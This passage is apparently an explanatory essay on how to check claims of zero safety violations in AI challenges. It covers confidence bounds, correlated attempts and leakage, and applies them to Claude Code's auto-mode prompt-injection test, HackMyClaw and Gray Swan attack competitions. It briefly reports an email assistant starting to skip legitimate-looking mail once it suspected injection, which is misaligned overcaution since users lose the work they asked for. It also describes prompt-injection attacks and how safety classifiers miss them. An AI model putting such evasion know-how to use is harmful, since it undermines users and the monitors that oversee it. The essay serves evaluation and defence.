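# Verifying a claim of zero safety violations in a public AI challenge

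## What a claim of zero violations asserts

A public AI challenge is a test in which an organiser sets rules for an AI system and lets outsiders see how well the system keeps to them. Some organisers invite people to try to make the system break the rules, while others run it through a prepared set of test situations. A violation is an action or output that breaks a rule the organiser set beforehand. An attempt is one try at producing a violation, or one run of a test situation. Many of the systems tested are agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a browser or a mailbox to carry out tasks for a user. A common attack on agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user.

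According to Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, and regulators have begun to treat these evaluations as the main empirical basis for oversight. The conventions for reporting them are still new. Consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation are "only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

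Take an invented case. A vendor sells an agent that reads and answers email for office staff. One rule of the challenge is that the agent must never send a file outside the company without the user's approval. The vendor announces that its agent finished the challenge with 0 violations in 500 attempts. A buyer who accepts that announcement as a reason to trust the product accepts six statements:

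1. The count is what the run produced. This fails if the vendor's software records a crashed attempt as a clean one.
2. The system in the test is the system on sale. This fails if the vendor changes the model, its instructions or its filters between the challenge and the release.
3. Neither the agent nor its developers had seen the test items. This fails if the items were already on the web when the vendor collected its training data.
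4. The vendor reported every run. This fails if the vendor entered several versions of the agent and announced only the one with the clean score.
5. The judge would have caught a violation. This fails if the judge reads only the agent's last message, and the file left the company three steps earlier.
6. The result says something about use outside the test. This fails if real attackers try things that nobody tried in the challenge, or simply keep going for longer.

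All of these failures can occur without dishonesty. A vendor may never find out that its training data contained the test items. Evidence for one statement also does little to support the others. For example, a complete and accurate record of all 500 attempts does not show whether the agent had encountered the items before. Even the count is often missing from real disclosures. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result reported with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

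### The basic terms

A transcript is the full record of what the system received, wrote and did in a run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published a guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which says such records include the prompts, the model's responses, its tool calls, what the tools returned, and data such as timestamps and error codes. If the email agent ends a task with the message "I have replied to the supplier," the transcript might also contain the command that attached the payroll file. Outsiders can use transcripts long after a test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recounts that after a loophole was found in SWE-bench, a test of programming ability, members of the public checked the stored logs to see how much it had affected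 the published rankings.

The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether an attempt produced a violation. A very simple judge uses keyword matching, which searches each reply for words of refusal and records no violation if it finds any. It would miss a violation in a reply that opens with an apology and then does the forbidden thing. A judge can also report violations that did not occur. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, report one family of attacks with an average success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under an AI judge with written scoring instructions.

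A seed is the starting number that fixes a program's sequence of random choices. If the organiser's program draws 500 test emails from a pool of 10,000 using seed 7, anyone who reruns it on that pool with the same seed gets the same 500 emails, while seed 8 gives a different set.

A held-out test set consists of test items that the system's developer has not seen. The organiser might write 600 emails, publish 100 for practice and keep 500 back for the test. This arrangement fails if there is leakage, meaning that test items or answers reach the developer or the system before or during the test. Seemingly irrelevant details can cause it. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest on the competition platform Kaggle whose organisers had processed the data files in order of their correct labels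 and left the timestamps in place, so contestants could predict the labels from the timestamps. In another contest, the organisers shuffled two batches of data with the same seed, and teams improved their scores by applying the order of one batch to the other. Sculley and colleagues advise treating a test as leaked from the moment anyone shares it online or sends it over a network to a model. This standard is severe, because any test of a model that runs only on its vendor's servers would breach it.

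A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. Under SHA-256, a widely used method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Hashes are used to detect whether a message has changed since its hash was computed (Dang, 2012, *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)*). An organiser can publish the hash of the test file before the challenge and the file itself afterwards, so that anyone can confirm that the two match. A hash published in advance like this is called a commitment, and it shows which file the organiser had but not whether the items in it were any good.

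### Repeating a run and testing afresh

An outsider who doubts the vendor's claim of zero violations can repeat the same run, with the same items, seed, software and settings, to see whether the result is again 0 in 500. They can also run a separate test with new items and preferably new people.

Repeating the test mostly checks the count. It can expose an invented number or a bookkeeping mistake. But if the vendor's judge misses some kinds of violation, a repeat with the same judge will miss them too, and an agent that had memorised the test items can still rely on memory. Only a fresh test shows how the agent handles emails it has not seen.

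NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a model's performance on the fixed questions in a test and its performance across the larger population of similar questions. It warns that evaluators often report one number without saying which they mean. The margin of error is wider for the larger population, because the test questions are only a sample of it. A buyer of the email agent cares about the larger population, because the agent will handle new emails rather than the 500 in the challenge.

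Repeating a test exactly is also difficult. Language models have a setting called temperature that controls how much randomness goes into their choice of words. Even at a temperature of zero, the output can vary, partly because of how a provider groups requests into batches, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Two providers may also serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. The guide therefore recommends that evaluators record the model version, the provider, all relevant settings and the hash that identifies the version of the test code. Without those details, if an outsider repeats the test and finds one violation, it is hard to tell whether the vendor misreported or the outsider tested something slightly different.

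The terms "reproducibility" and "replicability" are easy to confuse because the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) swapped their definitions in 2020, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* now uses "reproducibility" for an independent group getting the same result with the original authors' materials, and "replicability" for an independent group getting it with its own materials. Older papers still use the earlier definitions. The phrases "repeating the same run" and "testing afresh" are longer but avoid this confusion.

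### How much 500 clean attempts can support

Even if the first five statements hold (the count is right, the product is the one tested, the items were new, the vendor hid no runs and the judge missed nothing), the system may still commit violations. A system with a low violation rate will often get through 500 attempts without one by luck.

Let p be the true violation rate, the probability that any one attempt produces a violation. The probability that one attempt stays clean is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all n of them stay clean is (1 − p)^n. For n = 500:

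| True violation rate | Chance of 0 violations in 500 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 95% |

An agent that breaks the rule once in every thousand attempts would therefore produce the vendor's perfect score more than half the time, while an agent that breaks it once in every hundred would almost never do so.

To turn this into a single figure, statisticians ask for the highest true rate that would still give a result this clean at least 5% of the time. That is the 95% upper bound. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

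p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 500 attempts the bound is 0.597%, or about one violation in 167 attempts. The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. With n = 500, this approximation gives 3/500, or 0.6%.

Medicine has used this "rule of three" for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented it to surgeons who were reporting zero deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations, and credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. They computed the bound for published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the data were compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 operations or 12 in 100. The rule is close to the exact bound even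 in small samples. With 20 patients, it gives 15%, and the exact bound is 14%.

The bound of 0.6% is the highest rate of violations by the email agent that the vendor's data cannot rule out by the usual 5% standard. At that rate, another 500 attempts would produce about three violations on average. The bound is not an estimate of the true rate, which may be zero.

The same equation can be solved for n, the number of clean attempts a claim needs. For "below 1%", the vendor needs the smallest n for which 0.99^n is no more than 0.05, which is 299. For "below 0.1%" it is 2,995, and for "below 0.01%" Kaur gives 29,956. A claim ten times as strong needs about ten times as many attempts, all of them clean. With 500 clean attempts, the vendor can support "below 1%" but is far short of the number needed for "below 0.1%".

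Published bounds do not all use this formula. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of prompt injection against agents that manage computer networks, reports 0 unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios for one safeguard, with an upper bound of 1.58%. The formula above would give 1.24%. The published bound is higher because it comes from the Wilson interval, which has a lower and an upper end and splits the 5% allowance for error between them. Either method is defensible if the report names it. *NetInjectBench* also counts invalid outputs separately, and a vendor claiming zero violations should do the same. If 200 of the 500 attempts had ended in a crash, only 300 would count towards n, and the bound would rise to about 1%.

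Some statisticians dislike relying on the bound at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a 2002 paper in *The American Statistician*, argues that analysts should combine the zero with everything else they know about the risk, and that a deliberately cautious bound can do harm when someone uses it in a later decision. That is right for an analyst who has good prior information. But when a vendor makes a public claim, the vendor holds most of that information, and a sceptical outsider has no reason to share the vendor's starting beliefs. The bound needs only the count and two assumptions, both of which are open to inspection.

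### Whether the attempts are independent

The first assumption is that attempts are independent, meaning the outcome of one doesn't help predict the next. Challenges often break this assumption by running the same scenario several times. An agent that ignores a hidden instruction once will probably ignore the identical instruction again, so the second success adds little evidence.

The usual correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ, the correlation within a scenario, runs from 0 (repeats are independent) to 1 (repeats always agree). If the vendor's 500 attempts were 50 scenarios run ten times each, a correlation of 0.1 would make them equivalent to about 263 independent attempts, and the bound would rise from 0.6% to roughly 1.1%. With perfect correlation, they would be equivalent to only 50, and the bound would be 5.8%.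 Kaur cautions that putting the reduced number into the zero-event formula is only a first approximation, and recommends a statistical model that represents the correlation directly.

Repeated outputs from a language model on the same item are often highly correlated. *GYROval* (2026), a test of language models' cultural values, gave each model 225 short stories many times at temperature zero. Counting every run as independent would have inflated the sample from 225 to 6,750 and made the margins of error about 5.5 times too small. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by the same model carried as much information as between one and two independent ratings. More repeats add little, because the effective number of independent ratings per item cannot exceed 1/ρ.

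Human attackers create a different dependence. By Kaur's account, someone who sends the email agent a hundred messages, adjusting each after the last reply, has run one trial, because the messages are neither independent nor alike. An independent trial means starting again with another person or another seed. If 25 people made 20 tries each at the vendor's agent, the effective n may be nearer 25 than 500, and the bound for 25 clean trials is 11%. That figure bounds the chance that a whole campaign of 20 tries succeeds, not the chance that a single try does, so a report has to define its unit before either figure is meaningful. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, which gave four flagged prompts out of 328, with five responses sampled for each prompt. Those numbers give the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what a user experiences.

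### Whether the attempts resemble real use

The second assumption is that the attempts come from the conditions one cares about. If they don't, no number of attempts can make up for it. Kaur gives the general argument. Suppose a system misbehaves only on a certain kind of input, which is very rare in the test and very common in use. The test will almost always find no violations, and the system will almost always misbehave in use. So a clean test places no upper limit on the violation rate in use, unless someone adds an assumption that links the test conditions to the conditions of use. For the email agent, the challenge might have been entirely in English while half the buyer's mail is in Polish.

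Kaur compared two popular sets of adversarial test prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, so the test prompts may still resemble what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

The attackers' skill is also one of the conditions. A zero is informative only if the same effort would have broken an unsafe system. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that breaks an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One clean campaign is then nine times as likely if the system is acceptable. If the campaign breaks the acceptable system 85% of the time, the ratio drops to 1.5. Organisers can measure how often their attacks break an unsafe system by running them on a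 reference system they know to be vulnerable. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report the result. If the 500 attempts on the email agent would also have failed against every rival product, the vendor's zero is no reason to prefer its agent.

The bound concerns a single attempt, but a real attacker may make thousands and may keep the progress made in each. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences for harmful tasks with several steps. In one example, a task has four steps, and testers record ten failures and no successes at each. The paper calculates how many attempts an agent could make in use before those results no longer support, at 97.5% confidence, a chance of at most 1% that it completes the whole task. The answer is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back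 to the first step, but the paper's method supports only 10 if the agent keeps each step it has passed. Both figures also assume that success at each step is no more likely in use than in the test, which the test itself does not check.

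## Claude Code's auto mode: no successful attack in 720 attempts

In August 2026 Anthropic made a claim much like the email vendor's. Claude Code, its agent for programmers, edits files, runs commands and reads web pages. In manual mode, users approve risky steps one at a time. In auto mode, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) reviews steps instead and blocks any that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Other detectors scan web pages, files and tool outputs for planted instructions. If the agent can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

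Anthropic published the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, on 7 August 2026, a week before auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic argued that users had come to approve permission requests by reflex, since they approved 97% of them. It also reported several measurements of auto mode's safety, including a prompt-injection test in which no attack succeeded.

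### The test and its result

Anthropic commissioned the test from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside a test, such as leaked private data, financial fraud or stolen login details. Trajectory Labs tested three Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) in auto mode and in bypassPermissions mode, which lacks auto mode's safeguards. It also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a rival programming agent. Codex's Auto-review mode is the nearest equivalent of auto mode, and its Full Access mode is unguarded.

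| Models and mode | Attack success rate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models, auto mode | 0% | 0 of 2,160 |
| Three Claude models, bypassPermissions | 0.09% | 2 of 2,160 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

Anthropic gave the percentages, and the counts can be worked out from them. Its statement that none of "the 720 attack attempts" succeeded against the three Claude models appears to mean 720 attempts for each model, or 2,160 in all. Two successes in 2,160 attempts give the average of 0.09%. That average could not come from 720 attempts in all, because even one success would be 0.14%.

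The attackers had tuned their attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the comparison, so none of the tested models faced an attack made for it. If anything, this probably favoured GPT-5.6 Sol, because an attack tuned on one Claude model seems more likely to work on another Claude model than on a competitor's. But it also makes the zero a weaker predictor of how Claude Code would fare against real attacks, because anyone can subscribe to Claude Code, and a serious attacker would tune on the model that the victims use.

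Trajectory Labs connected both products to the web through the same simple browser tool, which lacked the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their own browser extensions. The test may therefore underestimate how safe users of those extensions are. Anthropic advises reading the results as a measurement of the underlying model, not of every safeguard a deployed product might have.

The models also ran at different settings for how long they reason before acting, "max" for GPT-5.6 Sol and "high" for the Claude models. Such settings can matter for how often attacks succeed. In a browser test in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 (the safety report that accompanies the model), attacks on the older Opus 4.8 succeeded more often with extended thinking than without it (31.5% against 17.8%), but attacks on Opus 5 succeeded slightly less often (3.70% against 4.30%). The published figures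 don't show which product the difference in settings favoured.

### Why ten runs of one scenario are not ten tests

For a single model, the zero-event formula gives a 95% upper bound of 0.42% on the attack success rate if all 720 attempts are independent. If only the 72 scenarios are independent, the bound is 4.1%. The correct bound depends on how similar the ten runs of each scenario are.

The ten runs of each scenario are probably quite alike, as with the email agent, because a scenario fixes nearly everything except the randomness in the model's output. Repeating a scenario ten times is a good way to learn how reliably the model handles it, but gives very little evidence about how the model would handle a scenario outside the 72 tested.

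This effect can be strong, judging by figures for an earlier model, Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, when that model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, success within 200 would have been practically certain. In about a fifth of cases all 200 attempts failed, so in the remaining cases a single attempt must have succeeded more than 17.8% of the time on average.

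These two figures allow a rough estimate of the correlation between repeats. Suppose each scenario has its own success rate, and those rates follow a beta distribution, a common assumption for data of this kind. A correlation of about 0.4 then fits both figures. Borrowing that number for Claude Code is a stretch, since the model, the interface and the attacks were all different, but it gives a plausible middle case:

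| Correlation between repeats | Equivalent independent attempts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.4 | 157 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

The auto-mode results can't show which row is right, because a run of zeros looks the same whether the repeats are independent or identical. The GPT-5.6 Sol results could help if they were broken down by scenario. The 137 successful attacks in Full Access mode might all be in 14 scenarios where the attack worked nearly every time, or they might be spread across all 72. Trajectory Labs presumably has this breakdown, but Anthropic's post doesn't include it.

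Pooling the three Claude models and treating all 2,160 attempts as independent would lower the bound to 0.14%, but the models faced the same 72 scenarios, and models from one company probably share many strengths and weaknesses. There may be even fewer than 72 independent tests. Kaur points out that the writers of such tests usually build their prompts from a modest number of templates. If the 72 scenarios were variations on 12 basic designs, and a model handled all variations of a design the same way, the bound would be 22%.

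The choice of unit also changes how much the result should shift a reader's beliefs. For someone undecided between a true violation rate of 1% and one of 0.5%, Kaur's formula implies that 720 independent clean attempts multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 38, while 72 multiply them by only 1.4. Kaur calculates that doubling the odds takes 138 independent attempts, so 72 would be hardly any evidence on this question.

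### What auto mode added

The Claude models did almost as well without auto mode, so it explains little of the gap between Claude's 0% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.83%.

Suppose auto mode had no effect at all. Then 2,160 attempts with auto mode would produce two successes on average, just as 2,160 attempts without it did. The chance of seeing none is

(1 − 2/2,160)^2,160 ≈ 13.5%.

By the usual 5% standard, that probability is too high to rule out luck. The calculation also favors auto mode, because it treats the 0.09% baseline as exactly known when it rests on two events. A better calculation takes the two successes as given and finds the chance that both would occur without auto mode. If auto mode made no difference, each success was as likely to occur with it as without it, so that chance is one in four. If both successes came from the same scenario, they amount to little more than one event, and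 the chance is closer to one in two.

These results don't mean that auto mode is useless, because a test can measure a safeguard only on attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and there were about two of those. The same test did show a difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was more vulnerable when unguarded. Successful attacks against it fell from 137 in Full Access mode to 42 in Auto-review.

Trajectory Labs could have learned more about auto mode by running it around a weaker model. Opus 4.7 was the obvious candidate, since the attackers had built their attacks for it. If those attacks succeeded 19% of the time against Opus 4.7 without safeguards, 15 independent failed attempts with auto mode on would have been enough to rule out luck at the 5% level. At a baseline of 0.09%, it takes about 3,200. Anthropic published no result for Opus 4.7, with or without auto mode. GPT-5.6 Sol partly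 serves as the vulnerable reference system that Kaur asks for, because its 19% attack success rate shows that the attacks can work, but Opus 4.7 would have been a better choice.

Anthropic has stronger evidence for auto mode elsewhere. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in the Opus 5 system card's browser test, the attack success rate was 3.7% without auto mode and zero across 129 scenarios with it. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, a model with a true rate of 3.7% would avoid a successful attack in all 129 by luck less than 1% of the time. The same result would be weaker evidence for Sonnet 5, whose rate without safeguards in that test was 0.93%, because at that rate 129 clean trials would happen by luck about 30% of the time.

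An older Anthropic test of safeguards for its browser agent had an even higher attack success rate without the safeguards. The safeguards cut the rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. Each figure is based on more than 2,000 attempts, and the attacker could adapt over 100 tries in each environment. The test is more informative about the safeguards than the Trajectory Labs evaluation, but less independent because the attacker was Anthropic's own.

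The August post also contains two tests of the classifier by itself. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that the classifier missed. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. They caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The software developer Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than constant human approval, but noted that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

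So the classifier does miss some attacks, and the zero in the Trajectory Labs test is not its error rate. A successful attack has to mislead the model and then get the resulting action past the classifier. If those two failures were independent, a 0.09% chance of the first and a 7% chance of the second would combine to about 0.006%, or one success in roughly 15,000 attempts. Confirming a rate that low by testing alone would take some 46,000 independent attempts without a success. Independence is doubtful, however, because an attack disguised well enough to fool the model may also be harder for the classifier to recognise. The 7% is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because Apollo designed its attacks to find the classifier's weak points. Anthropic warns against treating the figure as a miss rate on real traffic.

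### What an outsider can check

A buyer who relies on the result of zero successful attacks accepts the same six statements as the buyer of the email agent. Anthropic published something relevant to each.

| Statement | What Anthropic published | What an outsider would still need |
|---|---|---|
| The count is right | Success rates, number of scenarios and repeats | Transcripts, and the number of crashed or invalid runs |
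| The tested system is the one on sale | Models, modes, settings and version numbers | A public version that runs Opus 5 as in the test |
| The test items were new | A statement that Anthropic had not seen the scenarios | Evidence of who had access to them, and when |
| Anthropic reported every run | Results for four combinations of models and modes | A plan from before the test, or a full list of runs |
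| The judge was reliable | The kinds of harm that made an attack successful | Who or what judged the runs, and how often it erred |
| The result extends beyond the test | The model used for tuning the attacks | The scenarios, and results from attacks of other kinds |

An outsider can check the arithmetic without any of the missing material. Only about one in fourteen two-decimal percentages can result from a whole number of attempts out of 720, and both of the GPT-5.6 Sol figures are among them. This check would catch a typing error or a carelessly invented number, but not one chosen to fit 720 attempts.

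Anthropic says the test used Claude Code 2.1.205, the latest public version on 17 July, but that version may not have supported Opus 5. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of programming agents, reports that public versions did not recognise Opus 5 until 2.1.219 and that requests to Opus 5 failed under 2.1.206. Anthropic could have given Trajectory Labs early access through a special build or a temporary model name, which would explain the discrepancy, but the post doesn't mention this. Anyone who installs version 2.1.205 today probably can't repeat the Opus 5 part of the test.

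Repeating the old test would in any case be less and less informative about the current product. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before the post, and Anthropic acknowledged that the update could change the Codex results. Claude Code also changed. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes version 2.1.322 as of 12 November, by which time interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan.

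Trajectory Labs does not appear to have published its own report. In a job advertisement, *AI Red Teamer*, it calls itself "a stealth AI security startup" that works with leading AI companies. Apart from the question of who paid, the lack of a report means that the public knows the test only through the client's description. Even a short report from the company could settle how it judged the runs, whether it excluded any and which version of Claude Code ran Opus 5.

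Running a new test is easier, because anyone with a subscription can write scenarios and run them. Ji, Li and colleagues had already stress-tested auto mode in April, in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026). Willison hoped that Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted "more independent confirmation" before believing it.

### A later attack that succeeded

Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that a targeted attack on Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded 60–80% of the time, in samples of five runs.

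Rehberger cautioned that these small samples do not give a general success rate. Three successes in five runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for the true rate. Even the low end is far above the 4.1% bound from the Trajectory Labs test, so the two results seem hard to reconcile at first.

Trajectory Labs' and Rehberger's results can both be true because they are success rates for different sets of attacks. Trajectory Labs ran a fixed collection of attacks tuned on an older model. Rehberger designed an attack for the current model and mode and measured how often it worked. Suppose 1% of all attacks on Claude Code resemble Rehberger's and succeed 70% of the time, while the rest always fail. The overall success rate would be 0.7%, but a test without any attacks like his would record zero successes no matter how many times anyone ran it.

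The later attack may also fall outside what Trajectory Labs set out to measure. In an update to his account of the attack, Willison agreed with a commenter that it was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the attacker. So a test of prompt injection could be accurate and still miss this attack, though the category makes little difference to the person attacked.

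Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed, according to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026). His successful runs count as violations under a rule that forbids any action serving an attacker, but on Anthropic's view they don't if the rule covers only failures of the product to work as designed. A claim of zero violations therefore needs a published rule precise enough to classify cases that the organiser did not foresee.

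### Which claims a fixed set of attacks can support

Kaur separates how often a system fails from whether it can fail at all. A test with no failures is evidence of how often the system fails under the kinds of attack tested, but it is almost no evidence of whether the system can fail, since a system that fails very rarely will usually pass too. One failure that others can reproduce shows that it can. Rehberger's small sample is therefore enough to refute the claim that no attack can succeed, if the result holds up, but it does not refute the claim that none of these 72 scenarios succeeded.

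*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, by Seth and Sankarapu (2026), makes a related distinction between kinds of claims. Behavioural tests, in which evaluators observe only what a system does, are often adequate for "specified robustness", meaning resistance to a defined set of challenges. They cannot adequately show that a model has no hidden objectives or tendency to deceive, because a model that conceals such a trait during a test produces the same results as a model without it. Resistance to 72 given attacks is a claim that tests can support, since evaluators can see whether the model leaked a file without looking inside it.

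But Seth and Sankarapu also call a claim "fragile assurance" if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence does not support it. They stress that a fragile claim may still be true. By this definition, even the narrow claim about the 72 scenarios is fragile for now, because outsiders have neither the scenarios nor the transcripts. Publishing both would fix that, but a claim that auto mode stops prompt injection in general would still be fragile, because results from 72 scenarios do not support a conclusion about all future attacks.

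Regulators approve aircraft and medical devices after tests that do not cover every situation. Seth and Sankarapu argue that these products differ from AI agents because engineers understand comparatively well how they fail, and physics or chemistry limits the conditions they will meet. An attacker who writes text for an AI agent to read faces no comparable limit, and can study the defence before choosing what to write.

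Anthropic's post states that auto mode relies on classifiers and "does not eliminate risk", and it recommends that users still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. According to TechFeed's summary of the Opus 5 results, the company also warns that fixed benchmarks may overstate robustness because they leave out attackers who keep adapting. These caveats are right, and they are more candid than much of the reporting that Kaur reviewed. The headline claims are less careful. Under the heading "Auto mode reduces prompt injection risk", Anthropic writes that no attack succeeded "against any of our models", although the test covered three models and recorded only about two successes without auto mode.

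## Open challenges: an assistant nobody broke and competitions every model failed

Trajectory Labs ran a fixed collection of attacks against Claude Code. An organiser can instead publish a target, offer a prize and let strangers try whatever the rules allow. The attackers bring ideas the organiser never had, but the organiser no longer controls how hard or skilfully they try. Nobody broke the assistant in HackMyClaw, a challenge one person ran in his spare time, but attackers broke every model in two much larger competitions.

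### HackMyClaw: 6,000 emails and no leak

Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, describes giving an email address to Fiu, an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenClaw, a program that turns a language model into a personal agent. Fiu had access to a file of secrets, with about fifteen lines of instructions never to reveal them and never to run commands, change its own files or send data out because of an email. In February 2026 he posted the address on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and offered a prize to the first person who could send him the contents of the file. Posting there as cuchoi (2026), he explained that he added no elaborate defences because he wanted to test the model's own resistance.

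Within three days, 1,600 senders had sent 4,000 emails, and the secret had not leaked. By late June, the totals had reached about 2,000 people and 6,000 attempts, still without a leak, according to *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026). If all 6,000 attempts were independent, the zero-event formula would give an upper bound of 0.05% on the leak rate, or one leak in 2,000 emails.

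Some of the emails were not attacks, including a few that congratulated Fiu on reaching the top of Hacker News. After a few hundred attacks, Fiu began to skip emails that looked like prompt injection, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Google also suspended the mail account because of the traffic, and it took three days to get back. Skipping emails is arguably not a successful defence, because an assistant that ignores its mail isn't doing its job, and an ordinary inbox would not receive enough attacks to trigger this behaviour.

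Fiu also read emails in batches, checking its mail every hour at first and later every three hours, according to the challenge's website, hackmyclaw (2026). At one check an hour, 4,000 emails in three days come to about 55 per batch, and a subtle attack is easier to recognise among fifty crude ones. Fiu also kept notes in its memory between checks, and around the 500th email it wrote that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. If each hourly check counts as one trial, the first three days had at most 72 trials, and the upper bound on the chance that a batch causes a leak is 4.1%.

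The rules allowed attackers to use only email. A failed attempt got no reply, and the public log showed only the sender and the time, so participants couldn't tell a near miss from an email Fiu had skipped. Most of the attacks Irarrázaval saw were single attempts, and he considers a patient attacker who exchanges twenty emails with the assistant more dangerous than someone who sends twenty variations at once.

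The silence was realistic in one respect, since a careful owner would also forbid an assistant to answer strangers. Fiu's configuration was public, so a determined attacker could have got around the silence by building a copy and practising on it. But this takes time and money, and the prize was small and would go only to the first success. It was at most $500 until 26 February, when a new sponsor raised it to $1,000. At least two thirds of the emails had arrived by then.

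The count of zero violations covers only Fiu's rule against revealing the secret, because the prize was for getting it. If an email had made Fiu change its own files, Fiu would have broken another rule, but the sender would have won nothing.

Opus 4.6 may well have been hard to break by email, but attackers usually broke the same model within 200 attempts in the computer-use test that VentureBeat reported. Irarrázaval says he would also test weaker models next time, which would show whether the emails could have broken any model. Willison took the result as a sign that training against prompt injection is working, but still advised against any deployment where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

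### Two competitions that broke every model

Gray Swan AI runs a platform where people compete to attack AI systems. Its first large competition for agents, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI companies sponsored it. Participants attacked agents built on 22 models and broke every model repeatedly on every behaviour the organisers had chosen as a target.

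The second competition allowed only indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker cannot talk to the agent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers again broke every model at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 (roughly 60 successes in about 12,000 attempts) to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

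| | HackMyClaw | Gray Swan, 2025 | Gray Swan, indirect injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 2,000 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 6,000 | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Attempts per participant | 3 | About 900 | About 585 |
| Prize money | Up to $1,000 | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Feedback on a failed attempt | None | Immediate | Immediate |
| Models | 1 | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 1 | 44 | 41 |
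| Successes | 0 | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |

HackMyClaw's attackers concentrated on a single target, whereas Opus 4.5 faced only about 320 attempts per scenario on average in the indirect competition. It still failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (the other four belonged to a pilot round).

Opus 4.5 never failed in 24 of the scenarios. If Gray Swan had chosen only those, Opus 4.5 would have finished with no violations in about 7,800 attempts, a cleaner record than HackMyClaw's. A challenge with one scenario can easily happen to use one that the model handles well.

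### How the organisers judged a success

In the 2025 competition, each scenario specified an agent, its simulated tools, its rules and the attacker's goal. One agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records and a rule against looking up anyone but the current user. The attacker had to obtain information from another patient's record. An automated judge gave a quick first verdict, and participants could appeal to human experts at AISI.

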